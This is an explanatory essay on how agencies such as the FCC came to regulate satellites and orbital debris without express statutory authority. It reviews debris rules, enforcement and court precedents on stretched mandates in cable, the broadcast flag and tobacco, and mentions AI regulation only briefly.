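# When agencies with narrow mandates become de facto regulators of new technology: satellites, the FCC and lessons for AI

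## How a US agency gets its authority, and why the FCC licenses satellites

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The law that creates an agency, called its enabling statute, sets out what the agency may regulate, how and for what purpose. For the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that law is the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress wrote for telephones, telegraphs and radio 23 years before the first satellite flew. Yet the FCC has rules on how operators must dispose of dead spacecraft, and it has attached license conditions on how much sunlight satellites reflect toward telescopes. No statute expressly puts it in charge of either matter. The FCC is therefore a de facto regulator, an agency that in practice sets the rules for an activity Congress never assigned to it. Agencies usually become de facto regulators because they hold a license or an enforcement power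 that the makers of a new technology cannot avoid. Federal agencies have begun to apply older laws to artificial intelligence in much the same way, and the satellite case offers more than twenty years of evidence on how well this kind of authority holds up.

Courts enforce the limits in an enabling statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act, a judge must set aside a rule that goes beyond what Congress allowed, even if the rule is sensible. In principle, an agency that finds a danger its statute doesn't cover can either leave it alone or ask Congress for more power.

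Licensing can also extend an agency's reach. A city that licenses bars to sell alcohol, for example, can withhold the license from an owner who won't keep the music down after midnight, and the owner, who can't open without it, complies. Legally, such a condition must still serve the purpose of the license. But a court examines that only if somebody sues, and a company with an application pending and more to file next year has reason to accept a condition it might be able to defeat. The Space Review's *Taking the thumb off the scale*, an essay on the law of satellite debris, treats it as an open question whether a challenge is worthwhile for satellite operators, since they may have good legal grounds but a poor business case for antagonizing the FCC.

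### What the Communications Act requires of a satellite

The core provision is section 301, found in the U.S. Code as *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020). Under it, nobody may operate "any apparatus for the transmission of energy or communications or signals by radio" within the United States, or from there to a foreign country, without a federal license. Congress kept the channels under federal control. A licensee may use a frequency for a limited time but does not own it, and has no rights beyond the terms of the license.

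Section 301 does not mention satellites. Hearey (2020), in *When You Wish Upon a “Starlink”*, recounts how the FCC decided in 1970 that it had the authority to license them, while it was preparing its first rules for private communications satellites. Expecting objections, the Commission reasoned that a satellite is an apparatus that sends radio signals and that its being in space makes no difference. It also relied on section 303(g), in which Congress instructs it to study new uses for radio and "encourage the larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest". Congress has since added provisions on satellites to the Act. Section 303(v) of the U.S. Code gives the FCC exclusive jurisdiction over satellite television beamed directly to homes. The FCC's power to license a satellite's radio is no longer very controversial, and disputes now concern what it may require in return for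 a license.

In practice, the requirement covers nearly every commercial satellite that serves the United States, whatever its purpose, because operators need radio to send commands, check the satellite's condition and receive the data it collects. Laser links between satellites need no FCC license because they fall outside the radio spectrum, but operators still command their satellites by radio. The FCC therefore licenses imaging satellites as well as those that relay telephone calls. In November 2026, it authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites that would serve as data centers, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*.

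A company with a satellite licensed abroad still needs the FCC's permission, known as market access, to serve American customers. The debris rules that the FCC published in the Federal Register (2020) cover both American spacecraft and foreign spacecraft seeking access to the US market. The main exemption, for the federal government's own satellites, is narrow. The FCC does not license the Defense Department's satellites, but commercial operators that serve the military need an FCC license, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

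Strictly speaking, the FCC licenses only a satellite's radio. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the FCC order that created its new satellite licensing rules, Part 100, defines a "space station" as the communications equipment aboard and uses "satellite" and "spacecraft" for the physical object that carries it. The Commission explained that precise terms help it stay within its statutory responsibilities. Yet the order also uses the radio license to regulate the physical object. An applicant may now obtain a license before it has finished its plan for avoiding debris, but it may not launch anything under that license until it has filed the plan, and may not operate until the FCC has approved it.

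The FCC decides whether to grant a license by applying a public-interest standard. Under section 307 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, it "shall grant" a license if doing so will serve "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and section 309(a) requires it to determine whether each application meets that standard. The Commission must therefore license a station that meets the standard and refuse one that does not.

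The Act does not define the public interest. As explained by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the government's own use of radio, Congress left the FCC broad discretion to decide what the phrase means. Courts gave the FCC wide latitude in doing so. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), radio networks challenged FCC rules on contracts between networks and local stations, arguing that the Commission could regulate only the engineering side of broadcasting. The Supreme Court ruled against them. Hearey cites later examples, including a case in which appeals judges let the FCC refuse a radio tower that would endanger aircraft. In another, from 1978, the Supreme Court upheld limits on one company owning both a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same town, although the FCC does not enforce antitrust law.

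The dissent in the 1943 U.S. Supreme Court case argued that the Act gave the FCC no express power over network contracts, and that the Commission was claiming one "only as an incident of the power to grant or withhold licenses". Critics of the satellite rules make much the same complaint today.

Several smaller provisions of the Communications Act help the FCC apply the standard. Section 308(b) lets it demand facts about an applicant's finances, character and technical fitness, along with "such other information as it may require", and it can ask for more at any time during the license. Section 303(r) lets it prescribe "restrictions and conditions" needed to carry out the Act, so long as they are not inconsistent with other law. In Section 303(q), Congress did name a physical hazard. The FCC may order the owner of a radio tower to paint or light it for the safety of aircraft, and may even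 order the removal of a disused tower that the aviation authorities consider a possible danger. The Act has no comparable provision on physical hazards from satellites.

The FCC chose to narrow its own discretion in Part 100. It now presumes that an application that follows its rules serves the public interest, and it reserves closer review for listed cases such as foreign ownership, market access and requests to waive a rule. A later Commission could write different rules under the same statutory phrase.

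### Who oversees what in space

The United States has an international duty to oversee its private space operators. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each member country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of non-governmental activities. Domestic law determines which agency does this, and Congress has never given the whole job to a single agency.

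Three agencies each license some part of satellite activity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and reentries. It also reviews what a rocket carries, except for matters that the FCC or the Commerce Department regulates. Its authority largely stops once a satellite reaches orbit and resumes at reentry. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, licenses private remote sensing, meaning satellites that photograph or measure the Earth. The FCC licenses satellites' use of radio. Of the three, only NOAA has an express statutory power over the end of a satellite's life. The law requires its licensees to dispose of their satellites in a manner "satisfactory to the President". That power covers only remote-sensing satellites, not the communications satellites that now make up the great majority.

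Other agencies monitor satellites without licensing them. The Defense Department tracks objects in orbit, and the Commerce Department runs the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which warns operators of possible collisions. Hearey points out that operators decide for themselves how to respond, and that moving a satellite uses propellant it can't replace, which gives a company a reason to accept a small risk of collision instead of moving.

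Between launch and reentry, then, no agency has general authority over how a private satellite operates, including whether it avoids collisions, how long it stays in orbit after it stops working, and how bright it is. Doug Dawson, a telecommunications consultant, writes in CircleID's *Who Should Regulate Space?* that the FCC took on the first two when no other agency was regulating them and few people minded. By Dawson's count, there were about 4,200 objects in orbit a decade ago, of which 1,400 were working satellites. The FAA has also tried to fill part of the gap. In 2023 it proposed requiring launch companies to clear their spent upper stages and other launch debris out of busy orbits within 25 years, relying on a general power in its launch statute to protect public safety. The Space Review essay argues that the proposal goes beyond that statute, because Congress gave the FAA authority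 over launch and reentry but not over the time in between.

The FCC had an advantage over other agencies because every satellite operator already had to give it a description of the whole system before launch.

### The rules that decide whether an agency has gone too far

*Ancillary authority* is the FCC's implied power to regulate something its statute does not name when it needs to do so to carry out a duty the statute does name. Courts developed a two-part test for it in disputes that began with cable television. First, the subject must fall within the Commission's general jurisdiction, which is interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio. Second, the rule must be reasonably ancillary to the effective performance of a responsibility that Congress gave the FCC elsewhere in the Act. The second part tends to be harder to meet because the FCC has to point to a particular duty, and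 a general policy goal is not enough. In letters to the leaders of the House science committee, FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2026) described the agency's powers over spectrum and foreign ownership as express, and said the FCC may adopt debris rules "if ancillary to our spectrum management authorities".

*Chevron deference* was the rule, from a 1984 Supreme Court decision, that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress had directly addressed the question, the judge followed the statute. If the statute was silent or unclear, the judge asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable, and the agency usually won. In 2013 the Court applied the rule even to an agency's reading of its own jurisdiction.

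In June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for monitors aboard their boats, a cost their statute did not mention. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. The Court said that "abdication in favor of the agency is least appropriate" when the ambiguity concerns the agency's own power. Where Congress has plainly given an agency discretion, the court decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. This may matter a good deal for the FCC, since "public interest" looks like a grant of discretion, though one with very unclear limits. In 2020, Hearey was confident that stricter debris rules would survive a lawsuit, partly because of *Chevron*, and that part of the argument no longer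 holds.

Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorization from Congress, not just that its reading of the statute is the best one. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where it rejected a rule that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. The Court is most suspicious when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old statute, which is a problem for de facto regulators. However, it has never specified how large a question must be to count as major.

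The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. Granting a license can count as a federal action, so a private company's satellites may require a federal study. The law governs only procedure, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may still permit it. An agency can also create a categorical exclusion for a class of actions that it has decided in advance normally need no study. The FCC has long relied on one for most of its licenses, and SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported a vote to exempt satellite licensing from NEPA reviews altogether.

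*Standing* determines who may bring any of these arguments to court. A party must show a concrete injury that the challenged act caused and that a court order could cure. A satellite company that loses its license can easily show this. An astronomer who objects to a company's satellites has more difficulty, since the injury is more diffuse and its link to one FCC decision is less direct. It is easier to object at the FCC itself. Under section 309(d), a "party in interest" may petition the Commission to deny many kinds of application. The petition must include specific facts sworn to by someone who knows them, and the Commission can dismiss it without a hearing if it finds no substantial question of fact. A petitioner who appeals must still show the court a concrete injury.

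## How the FCC came to write the rules on orbital debris

Orbital debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments that can destroy working spacecraft. The FCC began to address it by collecting information from license applicants. Its first comprehensive debris rules, adopted in 2004 and summarized in the FCC's *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022), required each applicant to state that it had assessed and limited the debris its satellite would release in normal use, and the chances of an explosion or a collision. The applicant also had to explain how it would dispose of the satellite and how much fuel, if any, it would save for that purpose. These statements make up a debris mitigation plan.

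The 2004 rules set no deadline for removing a dead satellite. To judge the plans, the FCC borrowed a guideline that NASA had proposed in the 1990s, which gave spacecraft in low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometers) up to 25 years to come down after their missions ended. NASA meant this as a compromise between limiting debris and saving the propellant needed for a faster descent. The guideline did not bind private companies, but the FCC consistently applied it when licensing satellites outside geostationary orbit (the orbit about 35,800 kilometers up where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation). The 25-year limit therefore became nearly a condition of getting a license, although the FCC had never written it into a rule.

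Disclosure also took little work, which gave companies little reason to oppose it. The FCC estimated in *Space Innovation; Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024) that the debris paperwork, even after later additions, would take 28 respondents a combined 341 hours a year.

### The 2020 tests, worked through for one satellite

In April 2020 the FCC rewrote its orbital debris rules to include specific numbers. These largely follow the Standard Practices, guidelines that the US government wrote for its own space missions.

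- **Collision.** The applicant must state whether the chance that a satellite will hit a large object during its time in orbit is below 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The FCC assumes a risk of about zero for as long as the satellite can steer out of the way, unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- **Casualties.** If the satellite will fall back through the atmosphere, the chance that surviving pieces will injure or kill someone must be below 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.
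- **Disposal reliability.** The chosen method of disposal must have at least a 0.9 probability of working for each satellite. Large systems have a goal of 0.99.
- **Maneuverability.** The applicant must describe how well the satellite can change course, but the rules set no minimum.

Consider a 200-kilogram satellite with small thrusters and a frontal area of two square meters, in a circular orbit 600 kilometers up. A trace of air remains at that height, and drag slowly takes energy out of the orbit. The satellite loses height at a rate of

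ρ × (C<sub>d</sub>A / m) × √(μa)

where ρ is the density of the air, C<sub>d</sub> is the drag coefficient (about 2.2 for a satellite), A is the frontal area, m is the mass, μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity and a is the distance from the Earth's center. Of these, only air density changes much with altitude. On average it is almost five times greater at 500 kilometers than at 600. The example satellite would therefore sink by about 5 kilometers a year at 600 kilometers and about 25 kilometers a year at 500. Adding up the whole descent, with average densities from a standard model of the upper atmosphere, gives these approximate times for it to fall unaided:

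| Starting altitude | Time to fall out of orbit |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 years |
| 550 km | 5 years |
| 600 km | 12 years |
| 650 km | 25 years |
| 700 km | 50 years |
| 800 km | nearly 200 years |

The actual times can differ by a factor of two or more, because solar activity heats and expands the upper atmosphere. A heavy, compact satellite also stays up longer than a light, broad one.

At 600 kilometers, the example satellite would come down in about 12 years, well within the 25-year guideline. It would also easily pass the reliability test, because drag would bring it down even if everything on board had failed.

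Only the years adrift count toward the collision test. Suppose the operator's software estimates the risk of hitting a large object at 1 in 50,000 for each of those years. Over 12 years, the risk is about 1 in 4,200, well under the limit. At 800 kilometers, the same yearly risk would add up to about 1 in 260, and the satellite would fail the test unless its operator could show that it would first move the satellite to a lower orbit.

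Now suppose that two fuel tanks survive reentry and that each endangers 1.2 square meters, an area somewhat larger than the tank itself because it can strike a person standing at its edge. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometer on average, so the expected number of casualties is 2.4 square meters times that density, or about 1 in 26,000. Real assessments use the same method with the population beneath the satellite's own path.

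All of these limits apply to each satellite separately, so they do not cap the combined risk of a large constellation. If an operator flew 1,000 satellites that each had a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision, the chance of at least one collision would be about 63 percent. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on the combined risk of such systems, and in 2022 it put the question off again.

### From 25 years to five

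In September 2022 the Commission adopted a rule that the example satellite would no longer meet. A satellite that ends its mission in or passing through low Earth orbit, and relies on an uncontrolled fall through the atmosphere, must now leave orbit "as soon as practicable" and no later than five years after its mission ends. The FCC called this its first rule requiring operators outside geostationary orbit to remove their satellites.

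The five years start when a satellite can no longer steer away from collisions or, if it never could, when it completes its primary mission. The operator of the example satellite would therefore have to lower its orbit while the thrusters still worked. Going from 600 to 500 kilometers takes a change in speed of about 55 meters per second, which uses roughly five kilograms of conventional propellant. Disposal reliability also matters more, because compliance now depends on the thrusters working after years in space.

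Companies and researchers disagreed about whether the change was worthwhile. Supporters of the 25-year guideline cited NASA's finding that a five-year limit would reduce debris by 10 percent over 200 years, which NASA described as "not a statistically significant benefit." Darren McKnight, a debris specialist, replied that NASA's simulation left out debris created below about 800 kilometers because it falls out of orbit within decades. Until it does, operators have to fly through it. The most dangerous pieces are too small to track but large enough to disable a satellite, and McKnight put their share of the mission-ending risk in low orbit at 97 to 98 percent. The FAA estimated in 2023 that half a million objects between 1 and 10 centimeters across were in orbit.

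McKnight also argued that 25 years is a very long time to leave a dead satellite drifting, since it spans about five generations of spacecraft and 135,000 uncontrolled orbits. The guideline may have made crowding worse. Operators of satellites below about 650 kilometers met it without doing anything, which matches the table above. The debris-removal company Astroscale observed that operators who designed to the 25-year maximum had added to congestion around and below that height.

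The FCC sided with the critics of the guideline. NASA and the critics were partly answering different questions, since NASA had measured total debris over two centuries and the critics were concerned with the burden on operators in the next few decades. The FCC's choice seems reasonable on that basis, but it had little quantitative support. The Commission conceded that the rule's economic value was hard to estimate and still concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. The choice was also notable because a radio regulator had departed from the national space agency's published analysis.

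Industry support helped the FCC shorten the limit. SpaceX, the largest satellite operator, told the Commission that 25 years was far longer than most modern missions needed. A shorter limit was a relatively small burden on SpaceX, since it flew most of its satellites near 550 kilometers, where they fall out of orbit within about five years anyway. Some commenters wanted a stricter limit for large constellations, possibly one year, and the FCC promised to keep considering the idea.

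The FCC exempted satellites already in orbit and gave operators with existing licenses two years to adjust, so the limit applies to satellites launched after September 29, 2024. The rule took effect on September 9, 2024. Research missions can request a waiver, but giving students practical experience is not usually enough to get one.

The paperwork rules that the Commission adopted in 2020 took effect on the same day in September 2024, more than four years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve new federal information requirements, did not clear them until July 2024.

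### The companies that objected

Eight companies asked the FCC to reconsider parts of the 2020 rules. Six of them (Boeing, EchoStar, Hughes, Planet, Spire and Telesat) filed together, although not every company joined every request. They argued that the rules were burdensome and departed from the guidelines of expert agencies. Boeing, Planet and Spire added that the FCC could not fairly judge whether a satellite was "effectively" maneuverable without first defining the term.

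In January 2024 the Commission refused to make any changes (FCC, *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age*, 2024). It answered that the government's Standard Practices were written for government missions and invite further steps, so going beyond them was no conflict. It preferred to define "effectively" through individual licensing decisions. That approach is flexible, but it only partly answers the companies' objection, because the first applicants have no earlier decisions to consult.

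SpaceX and Kuiper, Amazon's satellite business, had also filed petitions. SpaceX objected to a rule that lets foreign-licensed satellites meet the debris requirement by showing that their home government directly and effectively oversees their plans. Kuiper wanted the FCC to require large constellations to keep their orbits apart. The Commission rejected both requests. The dispute was mostly over how strict the rules should be and whom they should cover. No court had ruled on whether the FCC had the legal power to write them.

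### The DISH penalty

The FCC's first debris penalty concerned EchoStar-7, a DISH Network television satellite that had been in geostationary orbit since 2002. That orbit is far too high for air to bring satellites down, so operators dispose of old ones by pushing them higher, into a "graveyard" orbit clear of working satellites. In a plan that the FCC approved in 2012, DISH committed to raising EchoStar-7 about 300 kilometers above geostationary orbit. It scheduled the move for May 2022 but discovered that February that the satellite had very little propellant left. EchoStar-7 ended up only about 122 kilometers above geostationary orbit.

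In October 2023 the FCC's Enforcement Bureau announced a settlement in which DISH admitted liability, agreed to pay $150,000 and accepted a compliance plan. Months later, *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* cited the case as the agency's "first-ever enforcement action" over a de-orbiting plan.

The case shows how a plan that a company discloses to the FCC can become binding. DISH proposed the 300-kilometer figure itself, but missing it was a violation because the FCC had approved it as part of the license. The case was settled, so no judge decided whether the FCC had the power it used. If DISH had refused to pay, it could have argued in court that the Communications Act does not let the FCC dictate where a dead satellite goes. It had little incentive to do so, because the penalty was tiny for a company with more than $16 billion in revenue in 2022 and DISH depended on the FCC for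 many other licenses. DISH's admission binds only DISH and concerned a promise in its own plan, so it is weak evidence of whether the five-year limit would survive a challenge.

### The debris rules in Part 100

In the July 2026 order that created Part 100, the FCC kept the five-year limit and turned several statements that applicants used to make into direct duties for operators. The FCC only encourages some of the measures described in the order, as the table shows.

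| Subject | Required | Only encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Position data | Operators must file predictions of each satellite's path with a space-tracking provider | Updates every 8 hours below 2,000 km and every 24 hours above; estimates of error; notice when a satellite cannot maneuver; registration before launch |
| Emergency contact | Operators must give the FCC a contact for collision avoidance and report changes within 10 days | Sharing that contact with other operators through the tracking provider |
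| Safety reports | Operators outside geostationary orbit must file by January 1 and July 1 each year | None |
| Trackability | Newly licensed satellites outside geostationary orbit must be trackable | None |
| Collision warnings | Operators must take all possible steps to assess and reduce the risk | None |
| Disposal | Satellites falling uncontrolled from low orbit must be gone within five years of the end of their mission, barring catastrophic failure | None |

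The rules on position data are the least settled. Every operator has to share the data, but the FCC let its Space Bureau, which licenses satellites, decide which tracking providers qualify and how often operators must report. The Bureau could therefore make the 8-hour schedule binding later. The Commission chose that schedule from a wide range of suggestions, including one company's proposal that operators report once a second for satellites below 4,000 kilometers.

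The twice-yearly reports cover close approaches, failed satellites and reentries. NASA asked for more detail, such as data on high-risk events and on whether operators had emptied fuel tanks and batteries at the end of a mission, but the FCC declined for now because of the burden. The FCC presumes that a satellite in low orbit is trackable if its smallest side is at least 10 centimeters. It allows smaller satellites if applicants explain how they will track them.

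The new words "barring catastrophic failure" loosen the rule. In 2022 some companies asked for a blanket exception for satellites that break down. The FCC refused and told them to seek individual waivers, which it said it would not grant liberally. In 2026 the FCC called the added words a "slight edit" that brought the low-orbit rule into line with the one for geostationary satellites. But failed satellites are the most likely to stay in orbit too long, so the edit could matter more than "slight" suggests.

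Part 100 also relies more on applicants' own certifications, and the FCC rejected a proposal to check periodically whether they were true. It plans to use penalties instead. An operator with a history of violations loses the presumption that its next application serves the public interest, and some breaches end a license automatically. An operator whose license ends this way must still keep control of the satellite until it leaves orbit.

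The order sets no calendar date for these changes to take effect. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), most of Part 100 takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, but certain sections must first pass review at the Office of Management and Budget. The Space Bureau has to announce the date. Until then, the older Part 25 rules apply, including the 2024 version of the five-year limit.

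### The FAA's withdrawn rule for rocket stages

The FAA tried to regulate the other large source of debris, spent rocket stages, and gave up. Under its proposal, *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023), launch companies could have met the 25-year deadline by bringing a stage down or moving it to an acceptable disposal orbit. They could also have retrieved a stage, but only within five years.

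The FAA withdrew the proposal on January 15, 2026, explaining in its notice, *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026), that the subject needed further study. Of the 40 comments it had received, seven questioned its explicit authority and six concerned costs. The agency planned to review both issues and did not rule out a new proposal.

The FAA asked for less than the FCC, with a deadline five times as long, and it too controls a license that companies need. The change of president in 2025 does not explain the different outcomes, because the FCC kept its five-year limit under the same administration six months after the FAA withdrew its proposal. One likely reason is that the FCC had reviewed disposal plans for 18 years and applied a 25-year standard to them before it wrote a deadline into its rules. By then, many operators already wanted a limit shorter than 25 years. The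 FAA sought a deadline while some launch companies were still disputing its power to impose one.

The FCC requires companies to bring their communications satellites down from low orbit within five years of the end of their missions, but no FAA rule sets a deadline for removing the rocket stages that put them there. Explosions of spent upper stages and satellites are the main source of the small, untrackable fragments that the FCC cited as a reason for its limit.

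## Cable television, the broadcast flag, tobacco and net neutrality: how courts treated stretched mandates

No court has ruled on the FCC's power over debris, so the best guide to how a judge might treat it is a group of older disputes in which an agency applied its statute to something Congress had not mentioned. The FCC claimed authority over cable television, the design of digital television sets and the conduct of internet providers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes. The agencies lost more of these cases than they won, and Congress later settled two of the four disputes with new laws.

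### Cable television

Cable television began around 1950 as a service for places with poor reception. A company put up a tall antenna, amplified the signals it caught and ran wires to people's homes. The Communications Act had separate provisions for broadcasters and for common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must carry anyone's messages. Cable fit neither category. In 1959 the FCC concluded that it had no general authority over every business connected with communications, and it asked Congress for a law. A bill reached the Senate floor, but senators sent it back to committee.

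Cable kept growing, from about 550 systems in 1959 to more than 1,800 in late 1965, and many systems brought in stations from hundreds of miles away. The FCC feared these imports would draw viewers and advertising from local stations. In 1965 and 1966, still without a new law, it required cable systems to carry local stations and restricted their duplication of those stations' programs. It also barred them from importing distant signals into the 100 largest television markets unless they could show that this served the public interest.

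A San Diego station complained that local cable companies were carrying Los Angeles stations. The FCC stopped the companies from expanding into new areas while it held hearings, and an appeals court ruled that it had no authority to do so. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. The Court rejected the companies' argument that section 2(a) of the Communications Act, which applies the law to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", only sets the scope of the Act's other provisions and gives the FCC no power of its own. It reasoned that cable was plainly communication by wire, and that Congress had given the FCC broad powers in 1934 because it expected the technology to change.

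The Court also tied the cable rules to the FCC's statutory duty under Section 307(b) to provide a "fair, efficient, and equitable distribution" of broadcast service among communities. The FCC had reasonably found that uncontrolled cable growth threatened that distribution, especially by weakening new and educational stations. The Court confined the FCC's power over cable to what was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibilities for television broadcasting. The two-part test for ancillary authority comes from this decision.

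The FCC won on fairly thin evidence. It admitted that it could not predict cable's effects with certainty, and its own hearing examiner had concluded in 1967 that permanent limits in San Diego were unwarranted. The Court accepted that the FCC could plan for foreseeable harm before it happened. It also did not treat the failed bills as evidence that the FCC lacked authority. The justices reasoned that an agency unsure of its authority should be free to ask Congress for clarity, and the House committee that considered a 1966 bill had expressly left the question to the courts.

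The FCC then went beyond protecting broadcasters from cable and required cable systems with 3,500 or more subscribers to produce some of their own programs. It defended the rule partly under section 303(g), the instruction to encourage wider use of radio that it had also relied on in 1970 to claim authority over satellites. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1972 by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that the FCC's position "strains the outer limits" of its jurisdiction. The FCC repealed the rule two years later after concluding that it could not force companies to produce good local programs.

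In 1976 the FCC required the same systems to build at least 20 channels and to set aside up to four for the public, schools, local governments and paying outsiders. Operators had to accept users on a first-come, first-served basis, could not control what those users showed, and had to provide one public channel free of charge. In *FCC v. Midwest Video Corp.* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court struck these rules down.

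The reason was section 3(h) of the Act, which said that a person engaged in broadcasting "shall not . . . be deemed a common carrier." The access rules made cable companies common carriers on some of their channels. Because section 3(h) did not mention cable, the FCC argued that it could impose the rules as long as they promoted the Act's goals. But the FCC's only claim to authority over cable rested on its authority over broadcasting. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the limits on the FCC's broadcasting authority also applied to its authority over cable, because otherwise the Commission's jurisdiction "would be unbounded."

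The ruling still left states and cities free to write access rules, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Midwest Video Case*. The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 revived much of what the FCC had attempted in 1976, but it gave the decision on public channels to local authorities. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* (2015), section 531 lets the local body that grants a cable franchise require channels for public, educational or governmental use. Section 532 makes systems with 36 or more channels offer 10 or 15 percent of them to outside programmers.

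By then the FCC had dropped its limits on distant signals. According to its own history of cable regulation, it did so in 1980, 12 years after it won the right to regulate cable. Congress has since changed the express mandate several times. The 1984 law freed most cable rates from regulation, but prices rose quickly, and in 1992 Congress told the FCC to regulate rates. In 1996 Congress ended much of that power, effective in 1999.

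### The broadcast flag

In November 2003 the FCC required digital televisions and other receivers made from July 1, 2005 to recognize a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that would stop them from redistributing a program, for example over the internet. Studios had warned that they would keep valuable programs off free television if viewers could spread perfect copies. The FCC agreed, although it conceded that the threat was "not imminent". Some supporters of the rule pointed to a section of the Act on licenses for digital stations, but the Commission relied only on its ancillary authority. One commissioner who voted for the flag said the matter might be better left to Congress.

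Nine library and consumer groups sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. To show standing, they pointed to a librarian at North Carolina State University whose library helped a professor put short clips of a Spanish-language talk show online for a course. The judges accepted this example as enough for standing because the flag would probably have blocked the clips.

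The court then applied the two-part ancillary test in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The dispute was over the first part, which limits the FCC to regulating communication by wire or radio. The Act defines such communication to include "apparatus" that is "incidental to such transmission", and the FCC argued that a television set always qualifies. The FCC may regulate a set while it is receiving a broadcast, but the flag had no effect until the transmission was over, such as when a viewer copied a recorded program to a laptop. In May 2005 the court therefore held that the rule regulated something other than communication and struck it down.

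The court struck down the broadcast flag rule without deciding whether it served one of the FCC's statutory duties. The FCC had argued that the rule would help it manage the switch to digital television, which Congress had scheduled for the end of 2006. That argument relied on predictions that viewers would copy programs, that studios would then withhold them, and that free digital television would suffer as a result. Southwestern Cable had also involved predictions of economic harm, but in that case the FCC was regulating companies as they transmitted television signals.

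In the broadcast flag case, the D.C. Circuit drew on an earlier case about the Sears Tower in Chicago. Residents had asked the FCC to halt construction because the building would cause ghost images on television screens. The Commission said it had no jurisdiction over buildings, and another appeals court agreed, rejecting the theory that the FCC may regulate any activity that "substantially affects communications". The D.C. Circuit also noted that Congress had passed narrow laws in 1962 and 1982 giving the FCC specific powers over receivers. Congress would have had little need to pass them if the FCC already had those powers. Because these laws were enacted, they were better evidence of what Congress thought than the failed bills in the cable case.

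The court refused the FCC's request for *Chevron* deference to its reading, holding that courts owe an agency deference only within the area Congress has delegated to it. The end of *Chevron* in 2024 therefore does not weaken this precedent.

TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reported that broadcasters promised to seek a law authorizing the flag, but Congress never passed one. Television stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in 2009 without the flag, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011. The same court later vacated FCC limits on how satellite television companies could encode programs to prevent copying. The Commission had again claimed ancillary authority, but according to Courthouse News, the judges found that Congress had meant the relevant 1992 law only for cable systems.

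### Tobacco

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave the FDA authority over drugs, including any non-food product meant to "affect the structure or any function of the body," and defined medical devices in similar words. For decades the FDA said the act did not cover cigarettes sold without health claims. In August 1996 it reversed itself, finding that nicotine is a drug because it alters mood and causes addiction, and that cigarettes are devices for delivering it. It also found that manufacturers intended these effects, because the effects were widely known and the companies had designed cigarettes to supply active doses.

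The FDA used this authority to keep tobacco away from children. Its rules banned sales to anyone under 18, required stores to check the ID of buyers under 27, restricted vending machines and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text. The proposal had drawn more than 700,000 comments, the most the agency had ever received on any subject.

Tobacco companies sued, and in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the FDA. The majority was willing to assume that cigarettes could fit the definition of a device, but it concluded from the rest of the statute and later legislation that Congress had excluded them.

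Much of the opinion concerns what would follow if cigarettes were devices. The Act lets the FDA permit only products that are reasonably safe for their intended use. The agency had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and no label could make cigarettes safe, so it would have had to ban them. But Congress had passed laws that regulated the sale of cigarettes and assumed that it would continue, so it plainly had not wanted a ban. The FDA's evidence of harm was its best argument for regulating tobacco, but it also strongly supported the conclusion that the Act did not give the agency that power.

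Congress had also passed six tobacco laws since 1965, on subjects such as warning labels and advertising, while the FDA said it had no jurisdiction. The majority concluded that Congress had in effect adopted the FDA's earlier position. The FCC had once disclaimed authority over cable too, but it won because Congress had not passed any legislation based on that disclaimer.

Finally, the majority said that judges should use "common sense" about how Congress would be likely to delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude". The Court drew on this early form of the major questions doctrine when it rejected the power-plant rule in 2022.

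In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the statute's words covered nicotine, that its purpose was to protect health, and that the FDA could choose a milder remedy than a ban. On the definition alone, the dissenters had the stronger argument. Their case on remedies was harder to make because it required reading flexibility into provisions that mostly specified what the FDA "shall" do.

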